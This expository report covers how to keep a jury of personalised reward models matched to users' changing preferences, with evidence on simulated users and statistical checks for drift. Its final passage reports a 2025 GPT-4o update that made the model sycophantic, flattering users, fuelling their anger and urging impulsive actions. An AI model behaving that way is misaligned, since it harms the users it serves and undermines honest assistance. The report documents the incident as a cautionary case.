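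The returning participants also helped test whether preferences from 2023 still improved a model in 2025. In four conversations on different subjects, they compared four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, and a pooled version was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together. A personalised version learned from the same ratings but also had a short learned code for each participant, a weighted sum of shared components much like a weight vector over a reward basis. A prompted version had no extra training, only a description of the participant in its instructions.

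Participants picked the personalised model's opening answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the standard model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After talking to all four, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points and the personalised model 5.8 points above the standard model on a 100-point scale. Pooled preferences therefore accounted for about three quarters of the personalised model's improvement. The 1.5-point difference between the personalised and pooled models was statistically significant, but participants did not reliably rank one above the other. Some of the improvement also came from length, because the tuned models wrote longer answers, which participants tended to choose.

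The personal codes may have added so little because they were two years old, or because there was little to personalise. Kirk and colleagues had no model trained on fresh preferences to compare against, so they could not separate these explanations. However, Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights added almost nothing even when the training and test answers both came from the original PRISM data, so the codes' age is probably not the main reason.

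### GPT-4o in the participants' seats

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their statement about AI behaviour and a description of their values in their own words. In one version of the test, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In a harder version, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

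The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Four models form six pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

The baseline for human consistency compares a ranking derived from each participant's ratings with the ranking that the participant gave directly. The last column of the table shows τ converted into a share of pairs.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
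|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 79% |

The human baseline comes from a single sitting. People asked again after a few weeks would probably agree with themselves less often, so the gap between GPT-4o and the human baseline may be smaller than it looks. The harder version of the test is also stricter than it seems, because GPT-4o judged different conversations from the participant's, and a real person might also rank the models differently after a second set of conversations. Neither point explains GPT-4o's poor result when it read the participant's own transcripts, where it ordered pairs correctly only slightly more often than chance.

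GPT-4o did much better for the group as a whole. Estimates of the models' overall strength from the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from the human rankings. Over 1,855 trials, random error in a model's share of first places is only about one percentage point, so even a weak signal in each judgement shows up in the total. GPT-4o also favoured longer answers about as strongly as people did, which probably helped, since the four models differed in length. But four models with clear differences are an easy test, and a jury often has to decide between closer options. When GPT-4o read the human transcripts, it reversed the order of the two tuned models, which people had rated almost equally.

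Simulated users were also far more sensitive to the order of the options than people were. With the order randomised, each position should win 25% of the time. For people, the shares ranged from 23.2% to 28.6%. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time. Adding more such users to a jury would not correct this, because they would all lean towards whichever draft came first. Shuffling the drafts separately for each juror turns the shared bias into noise, though it doesn't make any single juror more accurate.

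Simulated users also drifted towards familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only humans brought up abortion, Israel–Palestine, immigration to the UK or news from after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated users resembled one another much more than people did. The researchers measured how much the content of messages differed between every pair of users, then compared the distribution of these differences among humans with that among simulated users. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the gap was above 0.90 in every subject area and largest for conversations about emotional wellbeing. A developer who replaced some of a pool's members with users like these could easily mistake the greater uniformity for a growing consensus.

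She might also conclude that her chatbot had improved. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users typed about 150 words per conversation. The six prompt-based simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102, while UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, averaged 90. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and volunteered more about themselves, which made the chatbot's task easier. If such users replace people who leave, average satisfaction can rise between waves even if neither the chatbot nor anyone's preferences change.

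GPT-4o was already old when the paper was published, and Kirk and colleagues describe their prompting method as relatively naive. Newer models and richer records might do better, but a newer model alone doesn't seem to be enough.

### Demographics alone

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports tests of four language models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Each model received a respondent's demographics and predicted their answer. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real respondents with similar demographics who were outside the test sample.

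On the US questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model only matched it. Logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table scored 38.8%, while the language models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they had to give a single answer. Many of those questions use ten-point scales, where a near miss counts as an error, but the language models still did worse than the lookup table when the researchers gave partial credit.

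The language models did come close to the overall spread of opinion in the United States when asked for probabilities instead of one answer, but they greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured these differences with η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but for as much as 67% in the simulations. For a yes/no question and two groups of equal size, an η² of 1.5% corresponds to 56% support in one group and 44% in the other, while an η² of 67% corresponds to 91% and 9%.

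A jury of simulated conservatives and progressives could therefore seem sharply divided on a question where real conservatives and progressives barely differ. Such simulations are also a poor guide to where to recruit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. It exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of each model's predictions on the US questions, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was repeated.

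Simulated respondents can match the real percentages for each question even when their individual combinations of answers are unrealistic. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how well a set of simulated respondents covers the combinations of answers that real respondents give. Every language model it tested did worse than a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that draws artificial respondents whose answers are correlated in roughly the same way as real people's. These combinations matter for a jury because each juror has to rank all the drafts according to one person's combination of preferences.

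### When a person's own record helps

The best evidence for richer records comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. In the paper's latest revision, which uses much newer models than the first version, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of each person's record and had it predict their answers to General Social Survey questions. They first removed those questions and close equivalents from the record.

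| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with training on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

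Demographics added about one percentage point here, much as Chen and colleagues would predict, and the full record added about 13. The trained version used a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 69.0% with the same records before training. Training it on demographics alone gave only 62.2%, so most of the benefit came from the records. The two-week figure includes the noise in both sets of answers, so it isn't a strict ceiling.

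A developer may not need a two-hour interview with every juror. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. If other people have already answered the question she wants to predict, she may not even need a language model, since decision trees that used demographics and each person's other survey answers scored 72.6%. The trees can't be used when a new topic comes up and nobody has answered the question yet, but the prompted simulation can still make a prediction.

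Richer records also made the variation in the simulated population's answers more realistic. The answers varied 70% as much as real people's with demographics alone, and 87% as much with interviews and surveys. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) similarly found that, on attitudes to retirement, simulated people given a real person's survey answers were more varied than those given only demographics. But in economic games with real money, the full record didn't make predictions more accurate, and the simulated players still behaved too much like profit-maximisers.

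Judgements of chatbot answers may also be harder to predict than survey attitudes. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who chose answer A, answer B or "neutral" for helpfulness or harmlessness. Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their work and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers showed language models one to eight of a person's past judgements and asked them to predict other judgements by the same person.

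Averaged over all models and numbers of examples, accuracy for helpfulness was 49.6% with no personal examples, 50.1% with past judgements and 53.7% with past judgements plus the spoken explanations. For harmlessness, the figures were 45.2%, 48.9% and 50.5%. Predictions were less accurate with records of clicks and reading times than with past judgements alone. Accuracy was about the same with four examples as with eight. The recommended setup reached 55.8% for helpfulness and 58.1% for harmlessness, but the researchers chose it from 64 combinations after seeing the results, so those figures are probably optimistic.

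Some of the improvement was specific to the person. Examples from the annotator being predicted beat examples from someone else by 4.4 points for helpfulness and 2.8 for harmlessness. Yet on average the method did not reliably beat always predicting each person's most frequent label. He and colleagues emphasise that it also recovered 36% to 37% of the judgements on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, but random guessing among three labels would recover 33%, so this is a weak result for a jury meant to represent dissent. The study has no delayed retest, so it is hard to say how much better any method could have done.

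Asking jurors to approve their own simulations wouldn't show whether the simulations are accurate. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people build agents to represent their preferences about household energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. When people and agents answered the same questions separately, agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more decisive and more like one another than the people's were. Fell suggests that helping to build an agent can make people trust it too much. Household energy is unfamiliar to most people, so some participants may have adopted the agent's view as their own.

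### Two dates, neither of them today

A simulated user is based on information with at least two cutoff dates. The language model's training data cover public opinion and events up to one date, and the personal record stops on the day of the interview. Suppose Ana gave an interview in 2024 and the model's training data end in 2025. A simulation of her in 2026 can only extrapolate. It may well predict her general outlook correctly, since the PRISM participants' statements changed little in two years, but it has much less relevant information for a question about last month's scandal or a new chatbot feature.

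Surveying the same simulated panel twice doesn't show whether people's preferences have changed. If the records and the model are the same both times, any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) shows how large that noise can be. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, they moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time. Simulated respondents did so about twice as often under the standard methods, at 14.9% to 18.1%. The paper's own method lowered the rate to 7.4%, close to the rate for real people, but it still provides no information about real change.

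Replacing the language model is riskier still, because every simulated juror depends on it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a deployed model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement. When Park and colleagues simulated the same people with two models, simulations from demographics varied too little with Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-4o showed hardly any of this problem. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to Opus might therefore report that opinions had converged when they had not changed.

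More jurors don't fix an error that all of them share. If opinion is evenly split and n independent jurors answer, random error is 50/√n percentage points. Suppose that a model update also shifts every simulated answer towards "yes", raising the total by four points. The typical error is then

√((50/√n)² + 4²).

This is 6.4 points for 100 jurors and 4.0 for 10,000. A developer can measure the shift by running the old and new models on the same records and questions before switching, if the old model is still available. She can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, whereas a company can withdraw a model it hosts. But if she keeps the old model, its knowledge of the world stays fixed.

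A simulated user's persona can even change when the developer updates the chatbot under test. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of testing two health-coaching systems with a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. If one coach discusses training in technical terms, the language model simulating the user may fill in the missing details by playing a serious athlete, while with the other coach it may play someone who rarely exercises.

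To see how this distorts a comparison, suppose 60% of simulated users become athletes with coach A and 30% with coach B. Athletes are satisfied 80% of the time and everyone else 50% of the time, whichever coach they have. Coach A then satisfies 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of users and coach B 59%. Coach A seems nine points better, though the coaches are equally good. In an experiment with real people, random assignment would prevent this, because their sporting histories are fixed before they talk to a coach.

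Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated users about traits that the conversation should not affect, such as race, and comparing the answers between the two systems. They found differences in several families of language models. Specifying more of the relevant traits in the users' descriptions beforehand reduced the bias, but adding less relevant ones had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse. The check takes little effort and is worth doing every time a developer compares this year's chatbot with last year's.

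### Tests on later survey waves

The obvious way to test whether simulated users can follow changing opinion is to compare them with surveys from after their training data end, but few studies have done so. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reworded prompts to reduce the simulations' bias towards socially acceptable answers, and compared the results with the American National Election Studies of 2020 and 2024. In the 2024 survey, rewording brought the simulated answers closer to real ones on four of eight questions, including those on climate change and gay marriage, and it helped with the same questions in 2020. The correction therefore worked on surveys four years apart, at least for one model and these four questions. The comparison did not test whether the simulations can detect that opinion has moved.

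Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) designed a more direct test in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They compared simulated cybersecurity staff with surveys of the profession from several years, some from after the models' training data end. They included GPT-3.5-turbo, whose data stop in 2021, for contrast with newer models. Across the whole study, which also included a small comparison with six real professionals, the simulated answers were consistent with one another but differed systematically from the experts', with too little variation and too many middling responses. The researchers recommend using simulations to try out surveys and generate hypotheses, rather than to replace experts.

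Neither study followed the same people over time and tested whether a simulation built from someone's old record could predict which of their views would change. PRISM-X has the right participants for such a test, but it didn't repeat any comparisons from 2023. Even a good score on this test could mislead, because most people's views barely change in two years. A simulation that repeated everyone's old answers would score well while missing all of the drift.

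### What a developer can use them for

Simulated users work well for rehearsing a wave. They can reveal that a question is confusing or that a recording system fails halfway through a conversation, and their wrong answers do no harm. *Probable but Not Valid* notes that researchers in marketing and human-computer interaction also recommend them mainly for developing ideas and for pilot studies.

Simulated users can also help to choose questions. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues replicated, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, so the simulations gave a fair idea of which experiments would produce large differences. A developer with 500 candidate comparisons could put them all to simulated jurors and give real people the 50 on which the simulations disagree most. Kirk and colleagues recommend shuffling the options and starting conversations from current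 news, since simulated users won't raise recent topics on their own. Real people should also get some randomly chosen comparisons, because the simulations may agree on the questions where people have come to differ.

However, developers shouldn't use simulations to decide how many people to ask. Even with full records, simulations overstated the size of experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a developer who relied on an effect size overstated by that much would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24).

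The evidence doesn't support counting simulated answers as new opinion. If Ana left the pool in 2024, a simulation based on her record can extend her 2024 views to new questions, but it can't show what she thinks in 2026. Her old juror model may extend those views just as well. In a pool with a sliding window, adding simulated versions of departed jurors would bring back the outdated preferences that the window had just removed and give them a newer date. For a group that never joined the pool, the simulation would rely on demographics alone and probably be a caricature. A developer who still wants to use simulated answers has to collect some current human answers to correct them, a method the next section covers.

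## Monitoring and validating the ensemble from wave to wave

After each wave of interviews, a developer has to decide whether the jury still matches its users and, if it doesn't, which part to repair. The table sets out a six-step procedure for one wave. None of the studies described so far ran all the steps on a preference ensemble over successive waves, so the procedure combines survey statistics, drift detection and tests that researchers ran at a single point in time.

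| Step | What it can show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat anchor questions | Whether the population's answers have shifted | Standard in survey research |
| Test old juror models on fresh human answers, by group | Whose models no longer predict well | Gordon and colleagues compared groups at one date |
| Compare the error with test-retest agreement | How much of the error is ordinary noise | Keswani and colleagues measured stability over two weeks, for kidney choices |
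| Compare old and new weight vectors | Which concerns have gained or lost weight | Borrowed from drift detection |
| Look for choices the basis can't explain | Whether people care about something new | Eldagla and colleagues recovered an artificial preference at one date |
| Count the decisions an update would change | Whether the update matters in practice | Gordon and colleagues counted reversals between juries, but not between waves |

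### Anchor questions

An anchor question is one the developer repeats unchanged in every wave, such as the choice between the short and long necklace answers. She has to store the exact texts, because new answers from this year's chatbot would make it a different question. If she also keeps the anchors out of the juror models' training data, she can use them to test the models.

Suppose that 60% of 200 people preferred the short answer last year, and 52% of a new sample of 200 prefer it now. If opinion had not changed, the best estimate of the share would be 56%, and the usual test gives

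z = (0.60 − 0.52) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.6.

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 2, so the result is only weak evidence for or against a change.

If support really had fallen by eight points, two waves of 200 would detect it at the 5% level only 37% of the time. To raise this to 80%, she needs

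n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.08² ≈ 600

people in each wave. A fall of four points would take about 2,400. She can't make up for a small first wave later: even if she interviewed every user this year, last year's 200 answers would limit her chance of detecting the fall to 64%.

Interviewing the same people twice is more sensitive. Suppose that 26 of the 200 switched from short to long and 10 switched the other way, which gives the same net fall of eight points. Random wavering should produce about as many switches in each direction, so the test (McNemar's) uses only the people who switched:

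z = (26 − 10) / √(26 + 10) ≈ 2.7.

This is fairly strong evidence that some of them changed their minds, but it doesn't cover users who arrived since last year. The developer therefore needs to test both the old jurors and a fresh sample on the anchors.

She also needs to know whether people answered as carefully as before. Lin and colleagues check simulated users with "negative controls", questions whose answers shouldn't depend on which system the user talked to. A similar check for real people is to include a pair in which one answer breaks off mid-sentence. If the share who choose the broken answer rises from 2% to 10%, respondents have probably become more careless, which would also push the other anchors towards an even split.

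### False alarms

A developer learns little about what changed from one anchor, so she will want several. But if she tests 20 independent questions at the 5% level and nothing has changed, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). If she tests each question separately in five groups of users, she should expect five false alarms per wave.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 questions must reach the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but raises the sample needed in the example from 600 to about 1,140 people per wave. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05k/20, where k is its rank, and flags that question and all those ranked before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007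 and the rest are above 0.05, it flags three questions, whereas Bonferroni flags one. The trade-off is that up to about 5% of the questions the developer flags over the years may be false alarms.

The easiest safeguard is to name one or two main anchors before the wave begins and treat unexpected results on the others as hypotheses to test in the next wave.

### Testing old jurors on fresh answers

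Anchors show whether opinion has moved, but not whether the juror models still predict the jurors' choices accurately. To test this, the developer asks the old jurors to judge new pairs and measures how often the models predict their choices wrongly. She then compares this error rate with last year's, which must also come from answers the models weren't fitted to.

Part of any error is noise in the jurors' own answers. Suppose that people answer against their preferences at a rate q, and that a juror model is wrong about a share m of the preferences themselves. If these mistakes are independent, the observed error is

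e = q + m(1 − 2q), so m = (e − q) / (1 − 2q).

In the ten-person study described earlier, test-retest agreement of 68% implied a q of about 0.2. If the models' error has risen from 27% to 31%, m has risen from about 12% to 18%, so the models have become more outdated than the four-point rise suggests. This calculation assumes that q is the same for every question. A wave with more close calls has a higher q, and the developer would mistake the extra noise for staleness unless she also repeated some of the new questions.

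She can narrow down the cause by mixing pairs from last year's collection with pairs from the current chatbot. If the error has risen on both, the jurors have probably changed. If it has risen only on the current chatbot's answers, the models may simply be handling unfamiliar material badly.

Results by group are much less precise. Ten jurors who judge 20 pairs each give 200 answers, so the standard error on the group's error rate is at least 3.3 percentage points. A four-point rise in that rate would be undetectable, but a model that failed the group completely would still show up.

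### Weight vectors and missing concerns

With a frozen reward basis, the developer can compare this wave's weight vectors directly with the last wave's. The Wasserstein distance, which APA uses, summarises the difference in one number, but two samples from an unchanged population will still differ by chance. To estimate how large a distance chance would produce, she can shuffle the wave labels among all the jurors and recalculate the distance, a thousand times over. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the two waves probably differ.

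The difference between waves may come from a change in the interviews rather than in the people. If last year's jurors made 40 comparisons each and this year's made 20, the new weights will be noisier and more scattered. Both waves therefore need the same number of comparisons per person. They also need a similar mix of questions, because the penalty on large weights pulls untested weights towards zero.

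Comparing the average weight on each basis function is simpler and easier to interpret. If weights vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.4, comparing two waves of 100 jurors each can detect a shift of about 0.16 with 80% power. This comparison also suits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that fitted models mostly reflect shared preferences.

Neither comparison can detect a concern missing from the basis. To look for one, the developer refits the jurors' weights on some of their new answers and tests the refitted models on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the old basis still works. If it remains well below what test-retest agreement allows, she can examine the choices the models get wrong.

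Suppose 40 jurors each judge ten pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair admits uncertainty. The refitted models predict that jurors will choose this answer half the time, but the jurors choose it 58% of the time. If all 400 choices were independent, the z-score would be 3.2. But choices by the same person tend to be alike, and a correlation of 0.1 between them would lower the z-score to about 2.3. The average can also hide a new division among jurors. If half now value admissions of uncertainty and half dislike them, the two effects cancel. The developer should therefore split each juror's answers in half and check whether the juror departs from the models' predictions in the same direction in both halves.

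### Pairwise calibration

A developer can also test a jury against people who aren't on it. The property that Halpern and colleagues look for, a match between the ensemble's split and people's split on each pair of answers, is called pairwise calibration. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p\*)² ≤ ε,

where p\* is the share of people who prefer the first answer, p̂ is the weighted share of reward functions that do, and the average is over typical prompts and pairs of answers.

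A small ensemble can be enough. Suppose we draw k people at random and have a perfect juror model of each. The expected squared error on a pair is then p\*(1 − p\*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, this is at most 0.01, which still allows a typical error of up to ten percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many members.

In practice, nobody has perfect juror models, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable even for a single prompt. They therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. They train a reward model on the observed shares, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights of all the models, and repeat.

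They built ensembles of eight reward models for each of four datasets, three with human judgements and one with judgements from existing reward models. In many cases, two to four models matched the split in judgements on new prompts better than any single reward function that always picks a winner could. The improvement tapered off after about six models. Beating such a function is fairly easy. If people split 60–40, it has a squared error of at least 0.16, whereas three equally weighted functions that split two to one in favour of the majority's answer have an error of about 0.004. A single Bradley-Terry model could also give a probability of 60%, though it would still represent only one ranking of the answers.

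The measured error depends on how many people judge each pair. With n judges, even a perfect ensemble has an expected error of p\*(1 − p\*)/n, because the observed share is itself an estimate. For an evenly split pair, that is 0.025 with ten judges and 0.0625 with four. A developer who cut the number of judges from ten to four would see a large rise in error even if preferences had not drifted. She can correct for this by subtracting p(1 − p)/(n − 1) from each pair's error, where p is the observed share.

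An ensemble can have good pairwise calibration even if every juror model is wrong about its own person. If the developer accidentally swapped Ana's and Chloe's models, the jury's split would stay the same on every pair. Likewise, if Ana came to prefer long answers while Chloe came to prefer short ones, both models would be out of date but calibration would be perfect.

This matters only under some voting rules. Borda and Copeland need only the share of people who prefer each answer in every pair, so a perfectly calibrated jury elects the population's winner. Plurality and instant runoff need people's full rankings, which the pairwise shares don't determine. Suppose half of users rank answers short, medium, long and the other half rank them long, medium, short. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts medium first. If instead half rank them medium, short, long and half rank them long, short,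 medium, every pair still splits evenly, but medium gets half of the first choices. Halpern and colleagues note that pairwise data alone can't recover such preferences over larger sets.

They also prove a limit on how much of a calibrated ensemble can consist of "outliers", reward functions that disagree with people far more often than necessary. The limit hardly restricts anything on contested questions. In MultiPref, even a function that always sided with the majority would contradict about 37% of judgements. With an ε of 0.01, a function would have to disagree with people more than 100% of the time to count as an outlier, which is impossible. Calibration therefore can't replace tests of individual jurors.

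### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Fresh human answers are the most expensive part of all these checks. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data, stretches a few of them by adding many machine predictions. For an average, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of N predictions) − (average of prediction minus true answer, for n people).

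The subtracted term, called the rectifier, measures how far off the predictions are. Suppose 58% of 2,000 simulated users prefer the short answer. The developer also asks 200 real people, and 51% prefer it, while simulations of the same people give 59%. The simulations are eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%.

The correction works however bad the predictions are, as long as the 200 people are a random sample of the same population as the 2,000, and the predictor didn't learn from their answers. Precision is another matter. Each mismatch between a person and their simulation adds noise to the rectifier, and with poor simulations the result can be less precise than the 200 human answers alone. A tuned version multiplies the predictions by a factor η in both terms, and chooses η to minimise the variance:

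η = Cov(true, predicted) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(predicted)).

The table shows how many human answers alone would give the same precision as 200 human answers combined with 2,000 simulated ones, assuming opinion is evenly split.

| Simulations that match their person | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 118 | 208 |
| 70% | 154 | 234 |
| 80% | 222 | 297 |
| 90% | 400 | 478 |

GPT-4o matched PRISM-X participants on about 56% to 61% of pairs. At that accuracy, even with the tuned correction, 2,000 simulated users would be worth only about three to nine extra people.

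The developer also has to remeasure the rectifier in every wave. Suppose next year only 43% of real people prefer the short answer, but the simulations, which use the same records, haven't changed. With last year's rectifier, her estimate would still be 50%, and she would miss the entire fall. With a new one, it would be 58 − (59 − 43) = 42%. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), which identifies the method as a survey technique from the 1970s, makes the equivalent point about experiments, where the comparison between treatment groups is biased unless each group has its own rectifier.

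Random samples are hard to get, so Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the predictions with weights that correct for who answered:

θ̂ = (average of μ̂ over current users) + (average of α̂ × (Y − μ̂) over the people sampled).

Here Y is a person's real rating, and μ̂ predicts it from the person's characteristics, the content and a simulated rating. The weight α̂ is zero for people who didn't finish and larger for kinds of people the sample under-represents, much as in post-stratification.

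Suppose that older people are half of the users but a fifth of the sample, and that everyone sampled answers. The model predicts that 60% of younger and 70% of older people approve of an answer, whereas 62% and 50% really do. The average prediction is 65%. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the correction is

0.8 × 0.625 × (62 − 60) + 0.2 × 2.5 × (50 − 70) = −9,

and the estimate is 56%, which is correct. Good weights have made up for a bad prediction. If the predictions had been right instead, the differences would have averaged zero in each group and bad weights would have done no harm. This is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. It fails if both models are poor.

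Guerdan and colleagues tested it with artificial sampling bias. Averaged over their test conditions, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% of the time on PRISM conversations, for which GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings from real people, the intervals contained the true value 86% of the time, clearly short of 95%. Intervals from the tuned version of prediction-powered inference did so at most 1% of the time on either dataset.

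The method also assumes "no concept drift", meaning that the same kind of person rates the same content in the same way in the sample and among current users. This assumption fails if preferences drift in ways that the recorded characteristics don't explain. A developer can use the method to correct for who answered this year's survey, but not to turn the 2024 survey into an estimate for 2026.

### When all the judges agree

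A method that needed no human answers would be cheaper still. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, introduce BT-sigma, which infers how reliable several language-model judges are from their comparisons alone. It adds one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ((s(i) − s(j)) / c(k)).

All judges share the scores s, and a judge with a small c(k) separates good answers from bad ones sharply. For a score gap of 1, a judge prefers the better answer with probability 0.88 if c(k) = 0.5 and 0.62 if c(k) = 2. The method fits the scores and the c(k) together, so sharper judges have more influence on the ranking.

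On a benchmark of news summaries with eight judges, simple averaging had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 45.2 (100 means identical rankings), compared with 49.4 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 50.5 for BT-sigma. Most of the improvement came from fitting a common ranking, and estimating reliability added only 1.1 points. The judges that BT-sigma rated as reliable tended to agree better with people, and they produced fewer cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

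That signal doesn't work for a jury of reward models, because a model that gives each answer a single score can never produce a cycle, however outdated it is. BT-sigma also assumes a single correct ranking. If Ana and Ben rank the answers one way and Chloe ranks them the opposite way with equal confidence, the best fit follows Ana and Ben and gives Chloe a very large c(k), as though she were answering at random. The method is better suited to language models that judge the same quality, such as factual consistency, than to people with different tastes.

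It also can't detect drift that makes all the judges outdated in the same way. Suppose every judge learned from data collected when people preferred long answers, and people now prefer short ones. The judges still agree with one another and are just as consistent as before. Their comparisons are the same as they would have been without the drift, so no calculation on those comparisons alone can reveal it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without a ground truth, a consistent but biased majority looks the same as a correct one.

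### Deciding when to update

A developer who checks the jury every week also needs protection against false alarms that accumulate over time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine prediction-powered inference with confidence limits that hold at all checks simultaneously. Their rule raises an alarm when

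(lower limit on average error since deployment) > (upper limit on original error) + tolerance.

They tested it on image classification, question answering and telecommunications, but not on preference models. In the question-answering test, the monitor received one correct label and 15 machine-made ones at each step. The average error passed the tolerance at about step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. A monitor that used only correct labels raised the alarm at about step 530, so adding the machine-made labels reduced the number of correct labels needed by about 30. The researchers allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% over the whole run, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

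Averaging the error since deployment makes this rule slow to react when a jury has worked well for a long time. If the error was 20% for a year and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another year to reach 25%, even if the developer measures the error perfectly. Restarting the average after each update would shorten the delay.

A statistically clear change may also make no difference to what the chatbot does. To check, the developer can run the old and updated juries on the same drafts for 1,000 recent prompts and count how often they pick different winners. She needs a baseline, because two juries drawn from the same wave will also disagree. If the update changes 12% of decisions and two juries from the same wave differ on 9%, most of the changes could be due to chance in how the juries were drawn.

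The best prompts to show people are those on which the old and new ensembles pick different answers, since the two agree on 88% of random prompts. Participants who supplied no data for the update can choose between the two answers without being told which ensemble picked which. Detecting a 55% preference for the new ensemble's answers with 80% power takes about 780 independent judgements.

She should require more evidence for changes where a mistake would do more damage. Recalculating population weights takes little work and is easy to reverse, so she can do it in every wave. When she re-interviews a juror, she can add the new answers and moderately discount the old ones, which does little damage if the apparent change was noise. The fall from 60% to 52% would justify asking more people, but not discarding last year's jurors. Retraining the reward basis makes every stored weight vector obsolete,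 so she should first confirm in a second, independent sample that the basis is missing something.

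## Which changes to follow, and what happens when the AI system caused them

The checks in the previous section measure whether an ensemble matches what people prefer now. A developer whose ensemble passes all of them can still make her chatbot worse, because people's preferences sometimes change for bad reasons, and the chatbot itself may have helped cause the change.

### An update that users liked

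On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

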